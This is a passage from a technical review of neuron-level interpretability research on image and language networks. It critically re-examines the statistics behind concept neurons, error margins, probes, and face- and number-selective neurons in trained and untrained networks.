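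A longer account of the same work by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, lists how often each confirmed neuron responded to non-target images. The rates range from 16% to 85% and average about 56%. The paper defines a response as activation above 80% of the neuron's maximum, but these rates match the ones it reports elsewhere for any activation above zero. With the cut-off at zero, the best of the twenty neurons would be about 86% accurate on a balanced set, below the 95% that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite required in 2023. A higher cut-off might improve this.

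The non-target figures probably overstate false alarms. The team counted an image as non-target if it came from a search for another label, but a photograph found by searching for "skyscraper" also shows a building. This may be why the "building" neuron responded to 72% of its non-target images and was the only one to fail the significance test. The XTRAINS pictures avoid this problem because the program that draws each train also records what it contains.

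A confirmed label may also not be the best one. The team had two other systems propose labels for the same neurons: GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and CLIP-Dissect, a method based on CLIP. One neuron received three different results, all of which count as confirmed:

| Source of the label | Label | Target images that activated the neuron | Non-target images that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
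| Concept induction | footboard and chain | 89% | 67% |
| CLIP-Dissect | bedroom | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | bedroom | 96% | 36% |

The rows use different non-target images, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Still, "bedroom" fits better, and it is one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise. A footboard is part of a bed, so a neuron for bedrooms would respond to most pictures of footboards. Related train concepts can be confused in the same way. If a tenth of the trains that aren't war trains have a reinforced car, a perfect neuron for reinforced cars would also be 95% accurate for war trains.

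### Error margins

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, proposed publishing each neuron's label with an error margin, which is the share of non-target images that activate the neuron. They calculated it at four activation cut-offs: zero, and 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum. They then checked the margins on 1,050 photographs from the dataset they had used to train the network. These photographs already had object labels, and online workers added missing ones.

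In the table, the first number in each cell is the margin from the Google images, and the second is the rate for the annotated photographs.

| Label | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 85% / 45% | 58% / 34% | 20% / 15% | 2.9% / 3.8% |
| Building (two neurons together) | 43% / 11% | 12% / 5% | 2.3% / 1.5% | 0.2% / 0% |
| Buffet | 33% / 40% | 12% / 26% | 3.7% / 9.5% | 0.8% / 1.8% |
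| Crosswalk | 28% / 21% | 7% / 16% | 1.5% / 9.8% | 0.5% / 2.9% |

A higher cut-off removes most of the false alarms. But the published tables give the share of target images that activate the neuron for the lowest cut-off only, so they don't show how many crosswalks it misses at higher ones. Requiring several neurons to respond at once also reduces false alarms. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" responded to 52% of non-target images with the lowest cut-off, but only 29% activated that neuron and two other skyscraper neurons together. The three still responded together to 95% of skyscraper images.

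The evidence does not fully support Dalal and colleagues' conclusion that the margins hold for the annotated photographs, or are even too cautious. They ran 132 tests, one for each of 33 labels at each cut-off, and in 72 of them, non-target activation was significantly lower than in the Google images. They then ran a combined test using only the labels that had already passed, so a favourable outcome was almost guaranteed. At the 40% cut-off, non-target activation in the annotated photographs exceeded the margin for 15 of the 33 labels. Some of these differences are small, but the crosswalk neuron's rate was about six times its margin.

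They also misinterpret what a margin means. The buffet neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum for 12.4% of the Google images without a buffet. They infer that when the neuron exceeds this level for new images, at most about 12.4% of those images lack a buffet. But that share also depends on how common buffets are. If 100 of 10,000 new images show a buffet and the neuron detects all of them, it will also exceed the level for about 1,228 of the 9,900 images without one, so over 90% of its detections will be wrong.

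In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) applied the same approach to a different network design and another set of photographs. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the significance test. The 32 neurons responded to between 23% and 78% of non-target images. One confirmed label was "broccoli and cheese", although the network only distinguishes scenes such as kitchens and dining rooms. That neuron more likely responds to something that photographs of broccoli and cheese have in common, such as food on a table.

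The number of confirmed labels depends heavily on the criteria. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) labels neurons in a sound network. It counts a response only above 60% of the neuron's maximum, but confirms a label if half of the target samples produce a response. Its activation cut-off is stricter than in the photograph studies, but the required share of samples is lower, so its confirmed neurons aren't comparable with theirs.

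In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tested neurons in networks for agricultural images against measurable properties such as texture and edges. To avoid relying on significance alone, they used an effect size called Cliff's delta alongside the Mann-Whitney test. Cliff's delta equals 2A − 1, so for balanced samples without ties it is the rank correlation rescaled to have a maximum of 1. Unlike statistical significance, it doesn't grow just because there are more images. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a property, 13,164 (27.4%) passed on images not used to find them. The average rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones. The study tested only simple visual properties, so neurons in the deep layers may track concepts it didn't test.

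### Choosing the threshold

The cut-offs above apply to a neuron's activation for one image. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also set a threshold on the sensitivity score, which summarises the neuron's activations across all samples. They used fixed thresholds only for the 2023 count of concept neurons; for injection, they tuned a separate threshold for each concept.

Tuning starts with a high threshold that selects few neurons. The experimenter injects the concept into those neurons for each held-out picture and checks whether the network gives the answer the ontology requires. The experimenter then lowers the threshold to add neurons until adding them stops helping. In 2023, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 100 held-out pictures per concept and stopped once more than three added neurons had brought no improvement. In 2025, they used 80 pictures and stopped after 15 added neurons without improvement.

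If the threshold is too high, the selection leaves out neurons that track the concept. These keep their original activations, and the network's answer tends to stay the same even when it should change. If the threshold is too low, the experimenter also overwrites neurons that respond to other things, and performance gets worse again. This drop was sharp in the 2023 experiments. The best number of neurons differs between concepts. For empty trains, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite got the best results with 13 to 26.

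A tuned threshold therefore selects the neurons useful for injection, which may not be all the neurons that track the concept. If 20 neurons are enough to change the answer, tuning stops soon afterwards, even if 50 more separate the samples almost as well. Tuning also requires knowing the right answer for each altered picture. The ontology provides this for trains, but for a task without clear rules the experimenter might have to guess.

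The small number of held-out pictures adds some randomness. If injection works 95% of the time, the rate measured on 80 pictures has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Two thresholds whose success rates differ by one or two points can't be reliably ranked, so the exact number of selected neurons depends partly on chance. Waiting for 15 neurons instead of three makes it less likely that the search stops at a random dip.

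### How many samples the method needs

Labelled pictures are easy to get for XTRAINS but hard to get for most real tasks, so de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite repeated the procedure with totals from 10 to 400 samples, including those held out for tuning. With 60 samples, the network still gave the expected answer for more than 90% of test pictures. Results stopped improving at around 300 samples, and they got much worse when there was too little data to identify the concept neurons. The 40 samples that were enough in 2023 did not include the 100 pictures used for tuning, so the total was 140.

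Very small samples fail because too many unrelated neurons separate them by chance. If a neuron's activation has nothing to do with the concept, every order of the samples is equally likely. With eight positive and eight negative samples, the chance that it separates them perfectly, in either direction, is 2 in 12,870. Among two million such neurons, about 300 would do so by chance, far more than the 10 to 40 concept neurons that the method usually selects. With 16 samples of each kind, the expected number falls to less than 0.01.

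| Total samples | Used for scoring, after holding out a fifth | Unrelated neurons expected to separate them perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 positive, 4 negative | about 57,000 |
| 20 | 8 positive, 8 negative | about 300 |
| 40 | 16 positive, 16 negative | less than 0.01 |

The calculation assumes that no two activations are equal, so it is only a rough guide for a network with many zero activations. It also covers only perfect separation, and more neurons would come close to perfect separation by chance.

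Measuring a concept neuron's accuracy precisely takes more samples than finding a strong one. With 60 samples in total, 48 remain for scoring, and an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 320 scoring samples, the standard error is about 1.2 points. The smaller set is enough to find a neuron that separates passenger cars almost perfectly, but not to reliably distinguish a neuron that is 95% accurate from one that is 90% accurate.

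## Comparing relevant with non-relevant concepts

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found in 2023, and again in 2025, that the Type A network has neurons that separate positive from negative samples almost perfectly for all four relevant concepts, but none that do so for the four non-relevant ones. Their hypothesis predicts this result, but how strongly it supports a link with relevance depends on what scores neurons would reach by chance and how else the two groups of concepts differ.

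### The scores

In 2023, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite counted the neurons that passed a fixed threshold on each of their three scores.

| Concept | Rank correlation above 0.85 | Accuracy above 0.95 | Overlap score above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 13 | 20 | 16 |
| Passenger car | 15 | 19 | 18 |
| Reinforced car | 18 | 22 | 21 |
| War train | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| Each non-relevant concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

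All the neurons that passed were in the dense layers. Those for more abstract concepts were mostly in the later dense layers.

A count like this gives a neuron with 94% accuracy the same weight as one with 55%. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025) instead reported the average score of the 20 best neurons for each concept, choosing the 20 separately for each score. The number after ± is the standard deviation across those neurons.

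| Concept | Rank correlation | Accuracy | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | | | |
| Empty train | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.04 |
| Passenger car | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| Reinforced car | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| War train | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| **Non-relevant** | | | |
| Long wagon | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.22 ± 0.01 |
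| Open-roof car | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| Long freight train | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Mixed train | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |

The rank correlations for the relevant concepts are close to the maximum of about 0.87. War trains have the lowest overlap score of the four, probably because the network has fewer than 20 good neurons for them. Only nine neurons passed the threshold in 2023, so an average over 20 includes some weaker ones.

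The non-relevant concepts differ from each other more than we would expect from the 2023 counts. The figure for mixed trains, 84%, is closer to those for the relevant concepts than to that for long wagons.

### Scores that luck would produce

An accuracy of 60% is better than guessing, but the best 20 of about two million neurons would do better than 50% by luck alone.

We can estimate how much better by assuming that every neuron is uninformative, that the neurons vary independently, and that we use the same 400 pictures both to pick the best 20 neurons and to score them. Each neuron then has a probability of ½ of sorting each picture correctly, so the number it sorts correctly averages 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. The best 20 of two million neurons are the top 1 in 100,000. On a bell curve, that group starts about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, at 243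 pictures sorted correctly, and averages about 245. The expected accuracy is 245/400, or about 61%.

This estimate could be off by a few percentage points in either direction. The classifier chooses the best cut-off for each neuron, which raises the scores neurons get by chance. But neighbouring neurons in a convolutional layer take input from overlapping patches and have similar activations, so the network has far fewer than two million independent chances of a high score. With only the 10,000 or so activations in the dense part, the same calculation gives 58%.

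Long wagons and open-roof cars, at 60% and 61%, are therefore no better than chance. Their average rank correlations, 0.19 and 0.20, are also consistent with chance. An uninformative neuron's rank correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√399, or 0.05, so the best 20 of two million independent neurons of this kind would average about 0.23. The actual averages are slightly lower, as expected if many neurons are alike. Luck cannot explain the 67% for long freight trains, because it means 268 correct pictures, almost seven standard deviations above the average for an uninformative neuron.

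The estimate does not apply if de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite picked the neurons using one set of pictures and scored them on another. Neurons that had done well by chance would then fall back to 50%, and 60% would be a weak but real signal. They generally report results on 400 test samples, but they don't say which pictures produced these scores. Either way, a neuron that scores 60% gets two pictures in five wrong, which is too many for a concept neuron.

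Shuffling the labels would replace these assumptions with a measurement. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a related method on networks trained with rewards. It measures how much each neuron's activity reveals about a task variable and compares this with the results from 10,000 copies of the data shuffled in time. It applies Holm's procedure, a correction for testing many neurons, to limit the chance of any false detection to 1%.

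That approach would be impractical for two million neurons. Holm's procedure would require the best neuron to have a p-value below 0.01/2,000,000, or 5 in a billion, and 10,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value much below 1 in 10,000. A test that needs less computation would shuffle the 400 concept labels, rescore every neuron, record the average score of the best 20, and repeat this a thousand times. Each shuffle leaves the activations unchanged and so preserves the similarities between neurons. The thousand averages would therefore show how high the best 20 neurons in this network can score by chance.

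### Why mixed trains reach 84%

Mixed trains score far above chance, but the network may not have a neuron for them. Every picture labelled "mixed train" contains a passenger car, because the labels follow from the ontology's one-way rule. A neuron that tracked passenger cars perfectly would therefore respond to all mixed trains. Its only errors would be trains that have a passenger car but are not mixed. If q is the share of non-mixed trains with a passenger car, then on a balanced set

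accuracy = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 − q/2

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues published the probabilities behind the drawings, so q can be estimated:

1. Averaged over all lengths, walls and roofs, a wagon contains circles with probability 14.5%, is empty with probability 15.2%, and carries freight with probability 70.3%.
2. A train has one, two, three or four wagons with probabilities of about 14%, 36%, 36% and 14%. If the contents of its wagons are independent, 31.7% of trains have a passenger car.
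3. About 6.0% of trains have all three kinds of wagon and are mixed.
4. Therefore q = (31.7 − 6.0) / (100 − 6.0), or about 27%.

A perfect passenger-car neuron would thus score about 86% for mixed trains. The network's best 20 passenger-car neurons average 98%, which lowers the prediction to about 85%. These neurons would therefore produce roughly the measured 84% even if the network had no neurons specific to mixed trains.

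The match depends on how de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite drew the negative samples. The calculation assumes they chose non-mixed trains at random. If they instead drew from a collection that was half Type A trains, like the network's training set, q would be about 46% and a perfect passenger-car neuron would score only 77%, so something else would have to explain the rest of the reported score.

A better choice of negative samples would settle the question. If every negative sample had a passenger car but lacked either an empty wagon or a freight wagon, a neuron that tracked passenger cars would respond to both groups, and its score would drop to chance, while the score of a neuron that tracked mixed trains would stay the same.

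Long freight trains need a different explanation, because passenger cars are almost equally common in long freight trains and other trains (about 31% and 33%). A neuron that detected passenger cars perfectly would score only 51%, and one that detected reinforced cars perfectly would score about 59%. A neuron that detected trains with three or more wagons would score about 90%. The measured 67% could come from neurons that respond weakly to a train's length, perhaps because longer trains have more lines and shapes. An experimenter could check this by comparing long freight trains with other trains that have the same number of wagons.

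### Neurons that track the answer

The relevant concepts are also strongly associated with the Type A label. By the dataset's probabilities, about 82% of Type A trains have a passenger car and 86% have a reinforced car, compared with 21% and 32% of other trains. Long wagons and open-roof cars are nearly equally common in both groups. A neuron near the end of the network could therefore score well for a relevant concept just by tracking the network's answer.

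The table gives the accuracy a neuron would have for each concept if it distinguished only Type A trains from the rest. These are estimates from the same probabilities, again assuming random negative samples.

| Concept | Best 20 neurons (measured) | Neuron that tracks only Type A (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced car | 99% | 66% |
| Passenger car | 98% | 71% |
| Empty train | 99% | 93% |
| War train | 97% | 98% |
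| Mixed train | 84% | 69% |
| Long freight train | 67% | 51% |
| Open-roof car | 61% | 51% |
| Long wagon | 60% | 50% |

Passenger cars and reinforced cars provide the best evidence for concept neurons. Their neurons score 27 and 33 points higher than they could by tracking only the answer. Drawing the samples from a collection that was half Type A would raise the estimated scores for tracking only the answer to about 81% and 78%, still well below the measured scores.

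The result for war trains is much weaker. Most Type A trains are war trains, and only about 4% of the trains that aren't war trains are Type A, so the network's output detects war trains very well. The 97% could come entirely from neurons that track that output. Empty trains fall in between, since 99% is better than 93%, but not by much.

Choosing samples that all have the same label avoids this problem. For reinforced cars, an experimenter could use only trains that are not Type A, half of them with a reinforced car. For war trains, the positive samples could be war trains and the negative samples empty trains, all of which are Type A. A neuron that tracked only the label would be at chance in both tests. The second test would still not distinguish a neuron for war trains from one for passenger cars, because both would respond to every war train and no empty train. Adding negative samples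 that have a passenger car but no reinforced car would distinguish them.

Even neurons that passed these tests might have formed because the concept was associated with the label during training, rather than because the task required it. Mixed trains are some evidence against this. They make up about 18% of Type A trains but only 3% of others, yet the network seems to have no neuron for them other than those for passenger cars. But one concept is not enough to settle this, and "mixed" may be harder to compute because it combines three kinds of wagon.

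New training sets could separate association from need. In one, open-roof cars would be much more common in Type A trains, but the definition of Type A would stay the same. If the new network developed an open-roof neuron, association would be sufficient. In the other, passenger cars would be equally common in both groups. About 21% of the Type A trains would then have to be war trains and the rest empty trains. For 25,000 pictures, half of them Type A, this would require roughly 9,900 empty trains, and XTRAINS should contain more than 15,000. A passenger-car neuron in that network could not result from simple association, because having a passenger car would no longer change the probability that a train is Type A.

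### The same concept in networks with different tasks

Comparing different concepts in one network leaves open whether the relevant ones are simply easier to see. A stronger design keeps the concept fixed and changes the task. In 2021, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did this with three networks trained on the same kind of pictures. Besides the Type A network, one recognised Type B trains and another Type C trains:

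- A Type B train is a passenger train (one with a long passenger car or at least two passenger cars) or a long freight train.
- A Type C train is a mixed train or a rural train. A rural train has an empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagons.

The concept "reinforced car" is relevant only to Type A, and "rural train" only to Type C. If networks develop representations of the concepts their task needs, each concept should be easier to read from a network for which it is relevant.

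De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested 11 concepts with probes, which combine many neurons. Each probe took as input all of the roughly 10,500 activations entering or produced in the dense part of its network. It was either a single artificial neuron or a small network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. They trained each probe on 800 labelled pictures, used 200 to select the best version, tested it on another 1,000, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The test pictures were new and balanced, so chance accuracy here is 50%.

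Relevant concepts generally had the highest probe accuracies and non-relevant ones the lowest. For example, probes read "reinforced car" best from the Type A network and "rural train" best from the Type C network. None of the tasks needs "open-roof car", and probes could not read it from any of the three networks. The table shows the four relevant concepts with the highest accuracies in each network.

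| Type A network | Type B network | Type C network |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced car: 99.5% | Freight wagon: 96.8% | Rural train: 98.2% |
| Empty train: 99.4% | Long train: 96.7% | Long wagon: 98.1% |
| War train: 97.2% | Freight train: 95.2% | Mixed train: 94.8% |
| Freight wagon: 93.7% | Passenger train: 94.9% | Freight wagon: 94.6% |

The last column includes two of the concepts used as non-relevant examples for the Type A network. No neuron in the Type A network detects long wagons better than chance, but a probe reads them from the Type C network with 98.1% accuracy. Both networks receive the same drawings, so long wagons are not too hard for a network of this kind to detect. Accuracy for mixed trains is 94.8% in the Type C network, more than the 86% that passenger cars alone would explain.

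A probe might still succeed by using a feature that accompanies the concept. To check this, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across each picture and mapped where covering the train changed the probe's output. In one example from the Type A network, the output of the passenger-car probe dropped when the square covered the wagon with a circle. In another, the train had two long wagons, and the output of the long-wagon probe dropped only when the square partly covered both. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite inspected 1,200 maps, from 12 probes and 100 pictures, and judged that 94% made sense for the concept. They made this judgement by eye and only for relevant concepts, but the result is good evidence that the probes respond to the right part of the picture.

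Two results were exceptions. Probes had difficulty with "long wagon" in the Type B network, although the concept is relevant there, and could read "long train" from the Type C network, where it is not relevant. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute the first to redundancy and the second to biased data.

The bias towards long trains in Type C is probably modest. Based on the dataset's probabilities, about 70% of Type C trains are long, compared with about 51% of other trains. In a balanced collection, a neuron that tracked only Type C would identify long trains with about 60% accuracy. The network may have needed length for another reason. Every mixed train has at least three wagons, so a rough wagon count helps rule out mixed trains.

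These exceptions weaken any strict rule that networks represent all relevant concepts and no others, but they are compatible with a general tendency. The three-network design is also limited because each network has a different architecture, which could partly explain differences in how well a probe detects "reinforced car". Training the same architecture on all three tasks would remove the architectural difference.

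Above all, probes cannot show that single neurons track these concepts, even though some probes needed only a few activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite published single-neuron scores for relevant and non-relevant concepts only for the Type A network. Scoring every neuron in all three networks would test the hypothesis directly. If it is right, the best neurons for reinforced cars should score near chance in the other two networks, down from 99% in the Type A network, and the Type C network should have a neuron for long wagons.

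### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

The single-neuron comparison used only eight concepts. If four of the eight had neurons that tracked them for reasons unrelated to relevance, the chance that those four would be exactly the relevant ones is 1 in 70. That would be fairly convincing if the concepts were independent, but they overlap. A war train is defined by a passenger car and a reinforced car, and the score for mixed trains appears to come from passenger cars, so the experiment has fewer than eight independent results.

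Testing more concepts would take almost no extra work, because every XTRAINS picture has 39 yes-or-no labels, covering features such as the size of the wheels, the number of wheels on a wagon, the shape of its walls and roof, and the type of cargo. The scores could be explored with a tool like *ConceptTracer* (2026), an interactive application that displays how a whole network, a layer or a single neuron responds to a set of concepts. An experimenter who scored all the labels could compare the full distributions for relevant and non-relevant concepts, instead of four concepts of each kind.

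Some of these labels would also help control for visual difficulty. One of the other wall shapes, the superellipse (roughly a rectangle with rounded corners), is exactly as common as doubled walls on both short and long wagons, but has no role in the definition of Type A. "Superellipse car" is therefore a much closer match for "reinforced car" than "open-roof car". Similarly, triangles are about as large as circles and nearly as common, at 11% of wagons compared with 14.5%. The negative samples for triangles should contain some other freight, such as diamonds, so that a neuron that responds to any wagon with freight would not score well.

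The probes already suggest that long wagons are easy enough to detect, but they provide no such evidence for open roofs, which none of the three tasks requires. Training a new network to recognise open-roof cars from the pictures could measure the difficulty directly. In 2021, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained convolutional networks this way for the relevant concepts in the table, choosing among 22 designs, and found that probes usually reached higher accuracy than these networks with the same number of labelled pictures. Doing the same for every non-relevant concept would show which ones a network can learn easily when trained to recognise them.

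The single-neuron comparison comes from one trained network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran their experiments five times on that network, so the standard deviations in the 2025 table do not measure how much another network would differ. A second network with the same design and data might represent passenger cars across many neurons instead of in one. An experimenter could train 20 copies from different starting weights and count how many develop a neuron for each concept. If all 20 had one for passenger cars, the experimenter could be 95% confident that at least 86% of such networks would develop one. Scoring the same networks before training would also show how much of the separation comes from the architecture alone.

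## Networks that carry concepts their task does not need

The Type A network has no neurons that track long wagons or open-roof cars well, which fits the claim that networks develop concept neurons only for concepts their task requires. But experiments on other networks contradict the broader idea that networks carry only the information their task requires. Probes can read grammatical tense from networks whose task did not require it, and some neurons in networks with random weights respond more to faces than to other objects. Only the face result concerns single neurons, because probes combine many neurons.

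### Properties that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built language tasks in which a chosen property was useless. Their networks took two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. To make tense useless, they trained one network only on the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, because a property that never varies can't help tell one answer from another. For comparison, they trained another on equally many pairs from the full collection, where tense varied. They repeated this with the subject's number (singular or plural) and, separately, with the object's.

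A probe then used the network's internal activations to predict each property in new sentences. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy for one of the network designs; guessing would score 50%. Some networks started with word vectors, lists of numbers that another system had already learned for each word, while others started with random vectors.

| Property | Ready-made vectors, property varied | Ready-made vectors, property constant | Random vectors, property varied | Random vectors, property constant |
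|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Keeping the property constant changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. Without the word vectors, accuracy for tense fell by about 20 points, so most of the information the probe detected had come from another system's training.

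This design has a weakness as a test of relevance, because if every training sentence is in the past tense, training creates no pressure to build or remove a representation of tense. Long wagons, by contrast, appear in only some of the train pictures, so a network might learn to suppress them as noise.

Ravichander and colleagues tested this case with an artificial task. The network received two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and classified whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, so its presence varied but was unrelated to the answer. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3% accuracy. Networks with fewer neurons retained less of this information but performed just as well on the task, so spare capacity may partly explain why the information was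 retained.

They also tried to remove the *c* by training the network against a classifier trained to detect it. That classifier's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier, trained afterwards, detected the *c* with at least 94.5% accuracy, so the network still carried information that the first classifier had failed to detect.

### What training enhances and suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a design closer to the train experiment, because they controlled which visible features were relevant. Each picture showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. They trained networks to name one of these features while the other two varied independently, then used linear probes to read all three. Each network saw seven of the ten values of each feature, so guessing would score 14.3%.

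Probes read all three features better than chance even before training, and they read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Training made the relevant feature easier to read, unless probe accuracy was already at the maximum. It made the irrelevant features harder to read, though they stayed above chance. In AlexNet, the irrelevant features also became harder to read from one dense layer to the next. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite applied their probes to the dense layers, where irrelevant features are likely to be weakest.

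Training could suppress a feature even when it was associated with the label. Hermann and Lampinen, for example, trained networks to name the shape when each shape usually appeared in a particular colour. Training mostly suppressed the associated feature by about the same amount regardless of how strong the association was, but slightly enhanced it once the feature and label matched 90% of the time. This agrees with the apparent lack of a dedicated neuron for mixed trains, despite their association with Type A.

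The network sometimes represented even task-relevant features poorly. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the network favoured colour, and shape sometimes became harder to read than before training. In each pair of features tested, the network favoured the one that was easier to read from an untrained network.

Another of their experiments shows why combinations of features may disappear more easily than the features themselves. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. One half of each list contained an easy clue to the label, which a single layer could extract. The other half contained a hard clue, which was whether two particular digits differed. Probes could read a single digit with around 80% accuracy even when the clue in its half was useless. But they could read the hard clue reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible probes did little better.

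Some simple arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose a probe reads each of two digits correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It judges correctly whether they differ if it gets both right or both wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Two fairly good readings of individual concepts therefore give a mediocre reading of their combination. If the task requires the combination, the network has to compute it while the individual concepts can still be read clearly. Otherwise, it doesn't need to compute the combination at all.

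### Selective neurons before any training

No concept is relevant yet in an untrained network, so any selectivity in its neurons must have another cause. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) examined 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They counted neurons as Fulde does, which gives 43,264 in the last convolutional layer. They classed a neuron as face-selective if its activations were significantly higher (p < 0.001) for 200 pictures of faces than for 200 pictures from each other category, such as hands, chairs and flowers.

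On average, 250 neurons passed. At most about 22 would be expected to pass by chance if no neuron's activation were related to the categories, so the selectivity is real. These neurons also responded more to new faces than to other objects, and less to faces cut up and rearranged than to intact ones. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) had found such neurons when they shuffled a network's weights instead of drawing new ones, in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*.

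But the threshold for passing this test is low. With 200 pictures in each category, a neuron can pass if a random face activates it more than a random chair about 60% of the time. If its activations for faces and chairs follow bell curves of equal width, they can be used to tell the two apart with about 57% accuracy. Many of the 250 may do better, but passing requires far less than the 95% accuracy that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite required in 2023.

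Baek and colleagues then trained networks on three collections of photographs and compared the face-selective neurons in these networks with those in untrained networks. They measured the sharpness of a neuron's selectivity as the difference between its average activations for faces and for other things, relative to the spread within each group.

| Training photographs | Face-selective neurons analysed | Sharpness compared with untrained networks |
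|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 4,267 | – |
| No recognisable faces | 2,452 | lower |
| Faces visible but not labelled | 3,561 | lower |
| Faces added as a class to recognise | 3,585 | higher |

The neurons became less selective than in a random network when faces were merely visible, but more selective when the task included recognising faces. This is some of the best evidence that a concept's relevance to the task affects single neurons. The comparison is imperfect because the added photographs came from the study's own face collection, so the network was also trained on more faces and on more pictures of the kind used in the test.

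### Neurons for number

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder's *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (2019) reports similar findings for number in a network trained only to recognise objects. The researchers showed the network pictures of 1 to 30 dots in three styles, which varied features such as the dots' size, density and shape. They counted a neuron as number-selective if its activation varied significantly with the number of dots but not with the style, and 9.6% of the 37,632 neurons in the last convolutional layer met this test. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) describes how Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-selective neurons in networks with random weights and used those neurons' activations to compare numbers of dots.

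Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, disputed the 2019 result. They repeated the test on an untrained copy of the network, and 12.8% of its neurons passed. When they used more pictures, the share in the trained network fell from 9.6% with seven pictures per combination of number and style to about 2% with 20 and zero with 80. They concluded that the original sample was too small for testing so many neurons and that the number neurons did not exist.

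Luck doesn't convincingly explain the original figures, though, because at the 1% significance level, only about 1% of neurons with no sensitivity to number should pass, however many pictures there are. The fall is more likely due to the requirement that style has no significant effect. With more pictures, the test detects smaller effects of dot size or spacing and disqualifies neurons that show them. The larger test therefore shows that no neuron responded to number alone, but many may have responded to number along with other things.

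Far more neurons passed when Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots. In that network, 68.4% of the neurons passed, and about 60% still passed with 100 pictures for each combination. Making number relevant to the task produced more number-selective neurons, and it also produced neurons that ignored the style of the dots, at least for pictures like those in training. When the dots varied 50% more in size, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%.

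The number neurons present before a network is trained on number may not be the ones that matter afterwards. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* reports that this training completely reorganised the representations in a brain-inspired network, and that the number neurons that had arisen from object recognition were not critical to what the network learned.

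### How random weights can separate concepts

A neuron with random weights still responds more to some inputs than to others, which can be enough to track a concept close to the raw input. Suppose half the pictures are entirely red and half entirely blue, and take a first-layer ReLU neuron with random weights and a constant of zero. Its activation depends on the sum of its red weights for a red picture and the sum of its blue weights for a blue one. The two activations differ unless both sums are negative, in which case ReLU turns both into zero. This happens a quarter of the time, so three quarters of such neurons separate red from blue perfectly without training.

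Most concepts are harder because pictures vary in many other ways. Let D be the distance between the average activations for pictures with the concept and for pictures without it, measured in the layer that feeds the neuron. Let S be the typical distance of a picture from the average of its own group. We can measure a neuron's separation as the difference between its two averages divided by its standard deviation within a group. If the weights are random and the pictures vary in many independent directions, this separation, before ReLU, follows a bell curve across neurons:

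average = 0, standard deviation ≈ D / S

The best of 43,264 independent neurons would be about four standard deviations above average. If D/S is 0.2, that neuron's separation is about 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 66%. If D/S is 0.5, the accuracy is 85%, and reaching 95% requires a D/S of about 0.8. Random weights can therefore produce a sharp concept neuron only if the concept changes the input a lot compared with everything else that varies.

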